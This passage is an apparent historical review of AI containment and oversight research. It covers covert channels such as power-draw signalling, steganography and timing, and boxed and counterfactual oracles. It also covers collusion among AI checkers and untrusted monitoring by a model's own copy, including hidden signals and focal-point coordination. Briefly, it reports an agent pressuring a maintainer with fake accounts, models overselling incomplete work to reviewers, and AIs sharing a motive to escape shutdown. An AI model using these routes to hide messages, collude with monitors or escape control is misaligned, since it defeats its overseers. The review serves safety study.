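The longer *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same researchers, lists some channels that Lampson would have recognised and some stranger ones. An AI could vary its computing so that the graph of its power consumption spells out a message, or hide a message in the pictures it produces. It might turn ordinary components into a crude radio. Log files are a channel to whoever reads them. Alarms may be one too, since the AI can influence what sets them off, and *Guidelines* suggests that monitoring systems might have to censor the details of an incident. A message could also reach someone without training who sees no harm in plugging in a cable.

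Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandbox and virtual-machine product they examined had contained a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and they expected more to be found. They recommended combining existing tools of different kinds, so that one flaw would not defeat the whole system, and adding tripwires where the AI could not easily inspect them. They also proposed adding noise to the AI's intended outputs to disrupt hidden messages, as Anderson's active warden did to pictures.

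They also took cost seriously, because researchers will work around a container that gets in their way. They distinguished three levels.

| Level | Who would accept it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Teams that do not expect a breakthrough and want no inconvenience | Firewalls, sandboxes, keeping sensitive information away from the AI |
| Medium | Teams that know they may be near human level and can bear modest costs | Erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs, live supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware |
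| Heavy | Teams that believe they have a superintelligence | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, full homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very remote place |

Babcock and his co-authors meant only heavy containment to hold a superintelligence, but they expected competing developers to reject it because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. Vinge had made much the same objection to Drexler's safeguards in 1993. Babcock and his co-authors presented containment as a temporary way to protect people while testing systems that would eventually need no box, such as AIs that learn human values or help their makers correct them.

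### Twenty questions

The main response to both hidden messages and persuasion in this period was to restrict the AI's output. Babcock's slides, published by MIRI, describe the strictest possible policy as asking a small number of multiple-choice questions. The answers contain only a few bits, too few for hidden messages or tricks.

If the operators ask 20 questions with eight options each, one answer carries log₂(8) = 3 bits, and all 20 carry at most 60 bits, however intelligent the machine is. A page of prose has about 3,000 characters. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English, the page carries about 3,000 bits, and it can carry several times as many if the writer may arrange the letters freely. At the rate for English, 60 bits amount to one short sentence. Millen's 512-bit key would take 171 of these questions to transmit.

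The 60 bits include the honest answers. If the operators can check an answer, the machine cannot use it to send anything else without them noticing. It can hide information only in its answers to questions where two options look equally good, or where nobody would recognise a wrong answer.

This ceiling holds only if the machine's choice of option is the only information that gets out. If the machine also decides when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the timing of each answer carries another log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. Twenty answers could then carry 260 bits, most of them through an unintended channel. The remedy is Lampson's masking, which here means releasing all the answers at a time the operators fixed in advance. The ceiling also applies only to a single session. A machine that remembers earlier sessions and answers 20 questions a day can send a 512-bit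 message in nine days through its choices alone.

Even a one-bit answer can do harm if people act on it, such as a yes or no on whether to release a new organism. Yampolskiy tried to exclude such cases by allowing only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI and whose possible answers seem equally likely beforehand. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, a malicious answer wastes three years, which the scientist might have lost anyway by guessing wrong. An honest answer saves a year and a half on average, because an unaided guess would be right half the time. A group of experts would review each question before anyone asked it, and only simple programs that could not release the AI would communicate with it directly.

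*The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges that this method makes the AI much less useful. Somebody has to write the options, so the AI cannot suggest a cure that nobody has thought of, object that the question is badly framed or explain its choice. The method is therefore no help when people need an explanation. It could still be very powerful when people can list the candidates and test the winner, as in a search for a drug molecule, because sixty bits can pick out one candidate from about 10¹⁸.

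The limit is also unlikely to last if the system performs well. After a run of excellent answers, the operators will want more options, then a sentence of explanation, and each relaxation will look small.

### Changing what the oracle gains

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formally modelled an oracle restricted to short answers and added a second design that allows long ones. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one message the oracle could write would get it released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle that maximises reward and may write anything would then write that message. The designers can either keep the message off the list of permitted answers or ensure that it earns no reward.

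The low-bandwidth oracle relies on the list:

1. The operators draw up a list of answers that they believe contains nothing dangerous. If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow everything shorter.
2. The oracle picks one answer from the list.
3. People read the answer, act on it and wait for the outcome.
4. They reward the oracle according to the outcome, and the episode ends.

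If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the reward for naming company *o* can be

R(o) = (n − r(o)) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r(o)* is the company's place in the final ranking. With eight companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the winner, 5/7 for the company that comes third and 0 for the one that comes last.

The oracle must seek only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message across several harmless answers. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the operators are confident that messages of up to five bits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which require ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete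 answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that releases them both, because nobody has examined the 1,024 combinations of halves that are considered safe individually.

People also hear the oracle's answer before the outcome is known. An oracle that names a share may lead investors to buy it, which can make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Some subtler questions, such as which research project is most promising, need a comparison. The operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

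The counterfactual oracle has a reward rule under which escape is worthless:

1. The operators ask for a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an estimate, *o*, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random event, with a small probability, determines whether the answer will stay hidden for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
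5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with *o*, pays the reward and ends the episode.

In symbols, R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by stating its true expectation. A common one is −(F − o)².

With that rule, let *p* be the probability of an erasure, and let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle's expected reward is

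−p × (v + (m − o)²)

Nobody reads *o* in that world, so *o* cannot influence *m* or *v*, and the oracle does best by answering *m*. The oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers, because people read its message only after the reward has been set to zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on this rule to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. They made public predictions partly self-fulfilling. If a company would have earned 6 without any prediction and the oracle publicly predicted 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would do best by predicting 10.5 for this company, because announcing that figure would raise the profit to exactly 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's public predictions are less accurate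 because it gets no reward for making them come true.

The design has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen 1 percent of the time, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. The automated judge must also be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer is erased. After an erasure, the operators must not put the question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

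The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, so it can easily include hidden messages. Its safety depends on the oracle pursuing exactly this reward and on the automated judge being impossible to manipulate. If the oracle learned some other goal in training, people would still read nearly everything it wrote. A wrong goal is less dangerous in the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only give answers on its list. But if that oracle had longer-term goals, it could still spread a message over several answers.

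### Putting less in

Chalmers had wanted to keep information about people away from the machine. Drexler proposed a way to do this in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), nearly thirty years after *Engines of Creation*. He assumed a hard case in which AIs can already improve other AIs without limit, nobody understands how they work inside, and commercial pressure ensures that people use them anyway. MDL stands for minimum description length, and a system's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down.

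An AI that can improve other AIs can also make them more compact. The operators would instruct it to produce the smallest system that can still learn, from suitable lessons, to pass a broad range of tests. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the compact system would lack it, along with history, biology and most other facts. It could not deduce the missing information from pure logic, just as it could not deduce whether its users speak English or Chinese. Specific plans for the outside world should be missing too, because they depend on specific facts.

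The operators would then teach each copy of this learner one narrow subject and record everything they put in. Drexler's examples include theorem proving and hypersonic aircraft design. Restoring a specialist from a saved copy after each task would prevent it from accumulating knowledge, in line with Lampson's ban on memory between calls. The specialists would answer in fixed formats, such as equations or engineering specifications. Another specialist would translate between them and the users and filter their messages. This specialist has the same role as the interpreter of 2012 but is in a better position, because the machines behind it ideally hold no information about people. It still needs some human language, so a weaker form of the old objection applies.

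The AI doing the distilling might hide plans inside structures that the new system needs. Drexler replied that a good distillation would replace complicated structures with new, compact ones, so nobody has to understand a suspicious structure to discard it. The operators could also start from an early saved version, before the AI became dangerous. The first reply works only if the product is as compact as possible, which nobody can check in general because no algorithm can always find the shortest program for a task. If the minimum is a million bits and the AI delivers a million and 500, it has had room to add 500 bits of its own.

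Drexler acknowledged that safe components can make a risky system, and that it may be very hard to judge what a specialist AI could infer from everyday information. Babcock and colleagues argued that an AI needs information about people to learn what they value, but that the same information helps it manipulate them. Contrary to Chalmers and Drexler's advice, developers later trained large language models on an enormous range of human writing.

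### What computability rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued on mathematical grounds in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is impossible in principle. They narrowed the claim to total containment in the journal version, published under the same title in 2021.

Their proof starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether running any given program will harm people. For any program T and input, one could write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether T stops. Since no program can do that in every case, the perfect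 checker cannot exist.

The proof rules out an inspector that can read any AI's code and always judge correctly whether it is safe, which people might well want. It has much less bearing on boxes. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard who refuses everything prevents all the harm but fails this definition, as does one who refuses whatever he cannot prove safe. Lampson had accepted that kind of guard in 1973, and the proof does not rule it out.

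The proof also assumes part of the isolation that boxing is supposed to provide. T is harmless while it runs because it has no contact with the world, and the harm comes from a separate action that the machine is free to take. Boxing is meant to prevent that action, but whether it does depends on which channels remain and how much information they carry, and the proof addresses neither.

An operator also does not need a method that works for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to identifying busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No single method works for all sizes, but the 2021 version points out that this does not rule out settling a particular size. The paper listed programs with five states as an open case, with about 40 machines unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled that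 case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. An operator can also impose a time limit, because running a program in isolation for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour.

The paper replies that such restrictions would defeat the purpose, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to be able to run any program and take in information about the whole world. This may be true, but it is an argument about usefulness, and the designers of low-bandwidth oracles had already agreed to make their systems much less useful.

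In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues added that approximate methods might reduce a checker's error rate to any level above zero. They compare this with smartphones, which people use every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and there is good reason for this doubt apart from the theorem. An error rate measures a checker's performance on some collection of programs, but an AI that is trying to get past the checker is not a random member of that collection and will look for the cases that the checker gets wrong.

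## Several AIs as checks on one another, 2012 to 2022

Adding a second checker with different blind spots can make the first checker's mistakes harder to exploit. But if the AI's answers are too advanced for people to judge, the second checker must also be an AI, and it might side with the AI it is supposed to check.

### Comparing several oracles

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information. They would all answer the same question, and a simple mechanism would show people the answer only if they all agreed. He expected this to reduce only slightly the risk that an oracle would slant its answers to serve a hidden agenda.

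The method works because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Suppose a question has one right option and 100 wrong ones, and each of three oracles independently lies a tenth of the time, picking its lie at random. The chance that all three tell the same lie is 0.1³ × 0.01², or one in ten million. But if the three share a hidden agenda, they will lie about the same questions and pick the same lie, so the chance is one in ten. For oracles that differ only slightly, the chance is probably closer to one in ten.

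Checking whether three short answers match takes no intelligence, so the operators don't have to trust another intelligent system, as they would with the AI interpreter proposed in 2012. But three essays will never match word for word, and only a system that understands them can judge whether they mean the same thing. Simple matching therefore suits the same narrow questions as the low-bandwidth oracle.

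*Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes his point that an oracle may be useful even if its goals differ from ours. One way to use such oracles is to compare answers from several of them, as long as they do not act together.

If they do, that is collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems that their overseers did not intend and that defeats a check. In a later online debate about the term, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, one participant preferred the dictionary definition, a secret agreement. That definition covers two AIs that pass hidden messages, but it would not cover the three oracles if each correctly guessed which lie the others would tell. They could then defeat the comparison without communicating, and an overseer would have no agreement to discover.

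### A balance of power

Some people hoped that many competing AIs would restrain one another, as rival states do. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that a world of several AIs would be kinder to people than a world of one. A balance of power mainly protects those who hold some of the power, and people might hold very little. Rival AIs could stop one another from taking over and still take what they wanted from everyone else.

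The economist Robin Hanson was more hopeful. *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, quotes a post in which he compared living among very capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care less about their neighbours' values than about whether those neighbours obey laws that protect property. He argued that if the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they hardly understood.

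On this view, cooperation between AIs protects people. But this depends largely on the AIs using the same law as people, and human societies have often enforced property rights among their own members while taking land from outsiders.

### Drexler's conditions

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended building one AI system from parts trained for different objectives. Self-driving cars already worked this way, with separate components for vision, control and route planning and no precise definition of what it means to drive well. He spent most of the essay on the objection that capable parts would collude. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, quotes with approval his conclusion that the argument for robust collusion depended on many unstated assumptions, which had to be stated before anyone could assess them.

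Drexler had long held a similar view. In a note in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish it. Drexler claimed that a set of superintelligent oracles can give trustworthy answers even if none of them is trustworthy, provided that the designers arrange them so that collusion fails. He assumed that designers can control the information each system receives in training and in use.

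In 2019 he listed five conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and in 2022 he added a sixth, on communication. Together they are:

1. The number of systems. A plot between two systems needs the silence of one partner, and a plot among twenty needs the silence of nineteen. Each extra participant is another chance for the plot to fail.
2. Sensitivity to defectors. A large number helps only if one holdout can ruin the plot. If the plot can succeed with partial support, the holdouts don't matter.
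3. Similarity. Systems with the same history and goals want the same things and can predict one another. Different training makes prediction harder, and opposed objectives give some systems a reason to expose the others.
4. Communication. Systems that can exchange information freely can agree on a plan. If information flows only through a few known channels, they have to hide the plan in permitted messages or manage without one.
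5. Repetition. Systems that deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what the others did, can punish a defector later. A single decision, with most actions hidden, leaves no opportunity for that.
6. Common knowledge. To rely on the others, a system has to know that they are in the same position and that they know it too. If it cannot tell how many others there are, or which of them are critics, it cannot tell whether collusion is safe.

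Adding more systems can make collusion easier or harder. One reader of the 2022 version objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because it is harder to stop a rebel in a larger circle from gathering enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies more difficult. Each is right about a different kind of plot. Suppose a plot needs any three willing systems, each system independently has a 30 percent chance of being willing, and the unwilling ones never report it. The chance that at least three are willing is about 16 percent with five systems and about 96 percent with twenty.

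A standard game shows the effect of repetition. Two reviewers know of a plot, and each can stay silent or report it. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If one reports alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. If they play only once, each scores higher by reporting, whatever the other does.

Let δ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose each reviewer stays silent until the other reports, then reports in every later round. Staying silent is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and reporting at once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 0.5, so the reviewers can sustain their silence if another round is more likely than not. Drexler proposed using a fixed version of each system that keeps no memory of earlier problems, much as Lampson's confined program kept no memory between calls. In 2022 he added that the systems do not need a shared clock,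 and without one they would have more trouble coordinating when to act.

Boxing had always made an AI less useful, and the designers of boxes expected competitors to go without them. Drexler argued that his conditions do not have this drawback, because they are good engineering anyway. Solutions will be better when several different systems propose them, and different critics will catch more mistakes. Giving each system only the information its task requires is also ordinary practice. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an arrangement in which competing models propose plans and people choose among them with advice from competing critics. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps while other systems monitor the budget and the results.

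Large language models fit this picture only partly. They can play many narrow roles, but another reader pointed out in 2022 that developers train them on much of the same text. Drexler replied that this would remove one of his six obstacles to collusion for some tasks. Shared training text probably weakens at least two, since it also makes the models more alike.

He argues from game theory and offers no experiments to show how much each condition matters. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, still wants researchers to study how collusion depends on the systems' similarity, number, communication and objectives.

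### Ten reviewers

Several AI reviewers are a stronger check when they decide independently. For example, ten reviewers might examine a piece of work that contains a plot, each with a 0.2 probability of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that none reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If they are copies that always decide alike, that probability is 0.8, the same as for a single reviewer.

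Independent reviewers can therefore make a fairly good alarm even if each of them usually stays silent. Twenty-one would bring the chance of secrecy below 1 percent, whereas a thousand identical copies would leave it at 80 percent. The rule for acting on reports also matters a great deal:

| Reviewers | Reports needed to stop the plot | Chance that it stays secret or goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, independent | One | 0.11 |
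| Five independent pairs of copies | One | 0.33 |
| Ten, independent | Two | 0.38 |
| Ten copies | One | 0.80 |
| Ten, independent | Six | 0.99 |

A majority vote among the ten reviewers is almost useless here. It protects against a few bad reviewers in a mostly honest group, but most of these reviewers stay silent most of the time.

The example assumes that every reviewer sees the plot and understands it, and that people believe the report and act on it. It also assumes no false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 2 percent of innocent work, at least one of the ten will object to about 18 percent of it. If one piece of work in 1,000 contains a plot, the operators will then get about 205 false alarms for every real one, and they may well stop reading the reports.

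Independence is the most fragile assumption, because reviewers can fail together without being copies of one another. Suppose there is an even chance that something in their common training data has taught all ten never to report. If it has not, each reports independently with a probability of 0.4. Each reviewer still reports 20 percent of the time on average, as before, but the plot now stays secret with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.50. Adding more reviewers with the same training cannot bring that probability below a half. To detect the problem, the operators would have to look at how often the reviewers fail on the same cases, since testing them one at a time would show the same average for each.

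The example also treats 0.2 as a fixed property of each reviewer, like the failure rate of a smoke detector. But a strategic reviewer will consider what the others are likely to do before deciding whether to report.

### The 2022 exchange

When Drexler posted his revised argument online in 2022, he complained that he had seen no explicit argument for robust collusion in the seven years since Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky responded with what he called the standard argument. He asked readers to imagine twenty entities much smarter than themselves, all of which do better if they all cooperate than if they all betray one another. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting to make them betray one another anyway. He argued that they could notice which outcome was better for all of them and choose it, without needing an ingenious trick.

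He sketched a procedure in which each system simulates a range of the systems it might be dealing with, estimates how far they would cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is above some threshold. This requires no messages, memory or second meeting, so cutting those off would not prevent cooperation.

Drexler had anticipated something similar in a 2019 footnote. He argued that a system clever enough to infer from very little evidence that others like it exist should also infer that there are systems *unlike* it, including judges and competitors with opposed objectives. It would then conclude that joint deception is risky. The two men disagreed about what a very capable system would conclude about systems it has not encountered, and nobody can yet test which of them is right.

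They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. He claimed only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, and an example of a different arrangement that fails does not refute that. Yudkowsky agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. But he wanted to know which systems developers could produce with their existing training methods, which give them little understanding of what a model has learned. Nobody in the exchange showed that collusion is inevitable, so Drexler's narrow claim was not refuted. But a developer has to know whether a particular arrangement will prevent collusion, and the six conditions don't include a way to measure that.

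Much of the wider discussion concerned whether AIs with different goals would have reason to help one another. One reader argued that they would be rivals, because each would eventually want control of everything. Another replied that rivals can still have a common interest in escaping. Suppose two AIs can either be shut down or escape and toss a coin for control of the world. If each values winning at 1 and every other outcome at 0, the toss is worth 0.5 to each and shutdown is worth 0, so both prefer to escape. The motive disappears only if each hates the other's victory as much as it values its own, which makes the toss worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as shutdown.

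Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than developers had. Developers can easily reward a critic for exposing a proposer's mistakes, but as with the counterfactual oracle, the reward helps only if the critic has learned to want it and nothing that conflicts with it.

People might also offer to side with any AI that reports the others. Yudkowsky thought people would make poor partners for an AI, because AIs could predict one another's decisions in detail and people could not predict an AI's decisions. He added that if people could understand an AI well enough to know it would keep a bargain, they could bargain with a single AI and would not need the others.

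Drexler objected to the picture of twenty minds deciding whom to betray. He preferred to speak of systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level, and pointed to language models, which have wide knowledge but learned it by predicting text. In an older passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals to decide how to think and what to find out. Drexler's case has since weakened, because developers now train language models to carry out long tasks as agents. The model that created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026 was one of these agents.

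Yudkowsky's most practical objection was that AIs watching one another for deception have to think about deception and other minds, which a colluding AI would also need to understand. He thought it would be safer, though still likely to fail, to build one system that works only on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds. This resembles Drexler's own 2015 proposal, in which the specialists know nothing about people, but a critic needs some knowledge of people to recognise a manipulative answer.

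Yudkowsky and Drexler came closest to agreeing about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that moderately capable AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked how people would use them to prevent a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering and planning, and to rehearse attacks, so that people could build strong defences before the stronger AI arrived. Under this plan, the checks have to hold only until the defences are ready.

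### Pairs and large ensembles

Another participant in these discussions took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. This participant found Drexler convincing on large ensembles, if they were carefully designed, but sided with Yudkowsky on unrestricted games between two players, such as debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. In such games, the participant expected the probability of collusion to approach certainty as the players became more intelligent.

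A rough calculation supports this distinction. Suppose an AI gains 100 if a plot succeeds, 10 if it reports the plot, and nothing if it stays silent and another AI reports. It should stay silent if it thinks the probability that all the others will stay silent is above 10/100, or 0.1. That requires only 10 percent confidence in a single partner, but about 89 percent confidence in each of nineteen partners who decide independently, because 0.89¹⁹ is roughly 0.1.

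If the nineteen all reason the same way, however, they will make the same choice, and the required confidence drops back to 10 percent. Yudkowsky's procedure would produce this result if very capable systems tend to reason alike even when their training differs. A larger reward for reporting raises the threshold, but an AI that expects to gain the whole world from a successful plot may not care much about any reward people can offer.

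The same participant also favoured giving AIs jobs in which collusion could achieve very little. In some search methods, a program divides a problem into branches and discards a branch only after proving that it cannot contain the best solution. An AI can suggest which branch to examine next or a faster way to prove that a branch can be discarded. Good suggestions save a great deal of time, but bad ones cannot make the final answer wrong, because the program checks every step the answer depends on. Colluding AIs could still slow the search or prevent it from finishing. This approach works for scheduling problems and mathematical proofs, where a simple program can check the result, but no such program exists for judging whether a proposed treaty is wise.

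## A model watched by its own copy, from 2023

Drexler and Yudkowsky argued in 2022 about superintelligences that nobody could build, but a smaller version of their question soon arose in practice. Language models were writing code and sending emails faster than staff could check them, and the cheapest capable reviewer was another language model, often the same one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that review their own changes to a program.

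Untrusted monitoring uses a model that might be working against its overseers to check the output of another model, often a copy of itself. The idea is part of AI control, a research programme that took shape in 2023. According to the talk *AI Control*, the programme tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe by assuming that a model is misaligned and planning for that.

### Trust or strength

The alternative is trusted monitoring, in which people have a specific reason to believe the monitor's reports. According to *Untrusted monitoring*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the reason might be that the monitor is weak enough for people to certify its alignment directly. But a weak monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing. A copy can, because it has the same abilities as the model it watches, but if that model is working against people, the copy probably is too. Armstrong, Sandberg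 and Bostrom faced this problem in 2012 with their AI interpreter, which needed roughly the same abilities that made the oracle dangerous.

Suppose a trusted monitor recognises 30 percent of harmful actions and reports all of those, while a copy of the monitored model would recognise 90 percent. Even if there is a 95 percent chance that the model is loyal, the copy may be worse at catching deliberate sabotage, because sabotage happens only if the model is disloyal, and then its copy is likely to be disloyal too. If a disloyal copy reports a tenth of the attacks it recognises, it catches 9 percent of all attacks, less than a third of what the trusted monitor catches. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.9, which gives about 86 percent, would therefore greatly overestimate how much sabotage the copy catches. The copy may still be much better at catching honest mistakes.

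### The new prisoner and the new guard

In the boxing debates, the prisoner was a superintelligence and the guard was a person. Here the two are equally capable, so the gap in ability that worried Vinge is gone. The guard doesn't get tired, and its operators can erase its memory between decisions. They can also run the same decision a thousand times and count how often the guard gives way, which nobody could do with Yudkowsky's gatekeepers. But the prisoner is much less confined. It already works with real tools, and the guard has to judge a stream of small actions instead of one request for release.

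The larger change is that a copy may be willing from the start to help the model it guards. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers started out determined to refuse, so the AI player had to win them over. Using a copy as the guard is close to the worst case under Drexler's conditions, because collusion needs only one partner and that partner is identical. Adding more copies doesn't help much if they all decide alike, as with the ten reviewers. But the operators still control what the copies can say to each other and what they remember.

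Persuasion also remains a problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that a separate instance of a model is useful as a reviewer, but that misleading write-ups sometimes convince it that unfinished work is complete. The author blames gullible reviewers and the models' habit of overselling their work, and doesn't think the models intend sabotage. The evidence is mostly one person's experience with two Claude models on unusually hard tasks.

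### Three ways for a copy to fail

A copy might approve something harmful because the work contains an agreed signal, a feature that both copies treat as a request not to report it, based on something they learned or exchanged earlier. It might also respond to a signal they never agreed on, since two identical models looking for a suitable mark are likely to pick the same one. Or the copy might be lenient towards work like its own, without any signal.

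People usually fear deliberate deception. In an example from Khullar and colleagues, a monitor stays quiet about an action once it infers that the action came from another copy of itself and is not part of a test. A signal would make that inference easier. A monitor can also be lenient without making that inference, and this kind of leniency needs different remedies.

### Secret collusion, formally

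*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as collusion in which the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocent.

They also give conditions under which secret collusion pays. An agent's objective is J = g + h, where g is its main goal, such as the return on an investment portfolio, and h covers the conditions attached to it, such as not committing fraud. The agent can behave normally (N), collude openly (O) or collude secretly (S). Two assumptions matter:

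- g(S) = g(O) > g(N), because collusion helps with the main goal whether or not anyone sees it.
- h(S) = h(N) > h(O), because overseers punish only the collusion they catch.

J(S) is therefore the highest of the three. If collusion raises g from 10 to 14 and the penalty is 6, normal behaviour scores 10, open collusion 8 and secret collusion 14. Motwani and colleagues also rank normal behaviour above open collusion, but that requires a further assumption, that the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would score 11 and beat normal behaviour. If overseers catch secret collusion with probability q and the penalty is 6, it scores 14 − 6q on average, which is better than normal behaviour only if q is below two thirds.

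Training towards a badly specified objective could be enough to cause this, without any intention to deceive. Whether it applies to a monitor depends on what the monitor gains from silence. It may gain a good deal if it has learned to pursue the success of the whole team's task, but nothing if it has learned to pursue accurate reporting.

To open a hidden channel, the agents need a set of possible messages, a way to encode them and a way to decode them. All three have to be common knowledge between the agents, although Motwani and colleagues say an approximation may be enough in practice. They distinguish the knowledge in an agent's input from the knowledge stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An overseer can read the input, but nobody can list everything stored in the parameters. Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so the overseer cannot rule out that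 training has left them with a shared convention, even if they have never communicated.

A worker can signal its copy to stay quiet with a single bit, whereas the prisoners in Simmons's story had to exchange enough information to plan an escape. Even a channel slow enough to be acceptable under the Orange Book could deliver that bit within seconds.

Motwani and colleagues go through the possible countermeasures and find a limit to each:

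| Countermeasure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Watch for unusual messages and penalise agents that send them | The overseer needs a precise picture of innocent messages, and some hidden messages fit that picture perfectly |
| Inspect what the agents know | Their knowledge is implicit in the parameters |
| Instruct the agents not to hide anything | This works only if they follow the instruction |
| Retrain the agents to stop them passing on a known secret | This is generally intractable if their shared knowledge is large or unknown |
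| Remove material about steganography from the training data | Complete removal is difficult and can reduce performance, and agents may learn the methods later |
| Restrict outside tools and sources of randomness | Agents also need these for legitimate work, and can generate randomness from sufficiently unusual inputs |
| Reword the messages | Agents can still choose what to talk about |

In 2024 they thought that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the models of the time, which were poor at the more advanced methods. All but the most general of these measures target a signal, so they would do little about a copy that is lenient without any signal.

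### Matching without agreement

If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of matching. When they win a prize only if they match, they often succeed by both choosing 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points because they stand out to everyone involved.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same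 developer's line matched substantially more often than a mixed group.

More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whatever came first in a shuffled list. This suggests that the models match mainly because they are alike, not because they predict each other's choices. Copies could therefore settle on the same signal with very little planning, but more reasoning would not reliably improve their chances.

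The experiments don't test the hardest part of collusion, which is finding a signal that stands out to both copies and to nobody else. An overseer can also guess obvious choices such as 1, 50 or 100. The copies may still have some room for a private signal, since the models relied more than people did on cues such as the order of the options, and less on culture.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

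To protect a copy of itself, a model has to recognize the copy's work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this ability using human summaries of 2,000 news articles and summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own, and had to say which it had written and, in a separate question, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90 percent.

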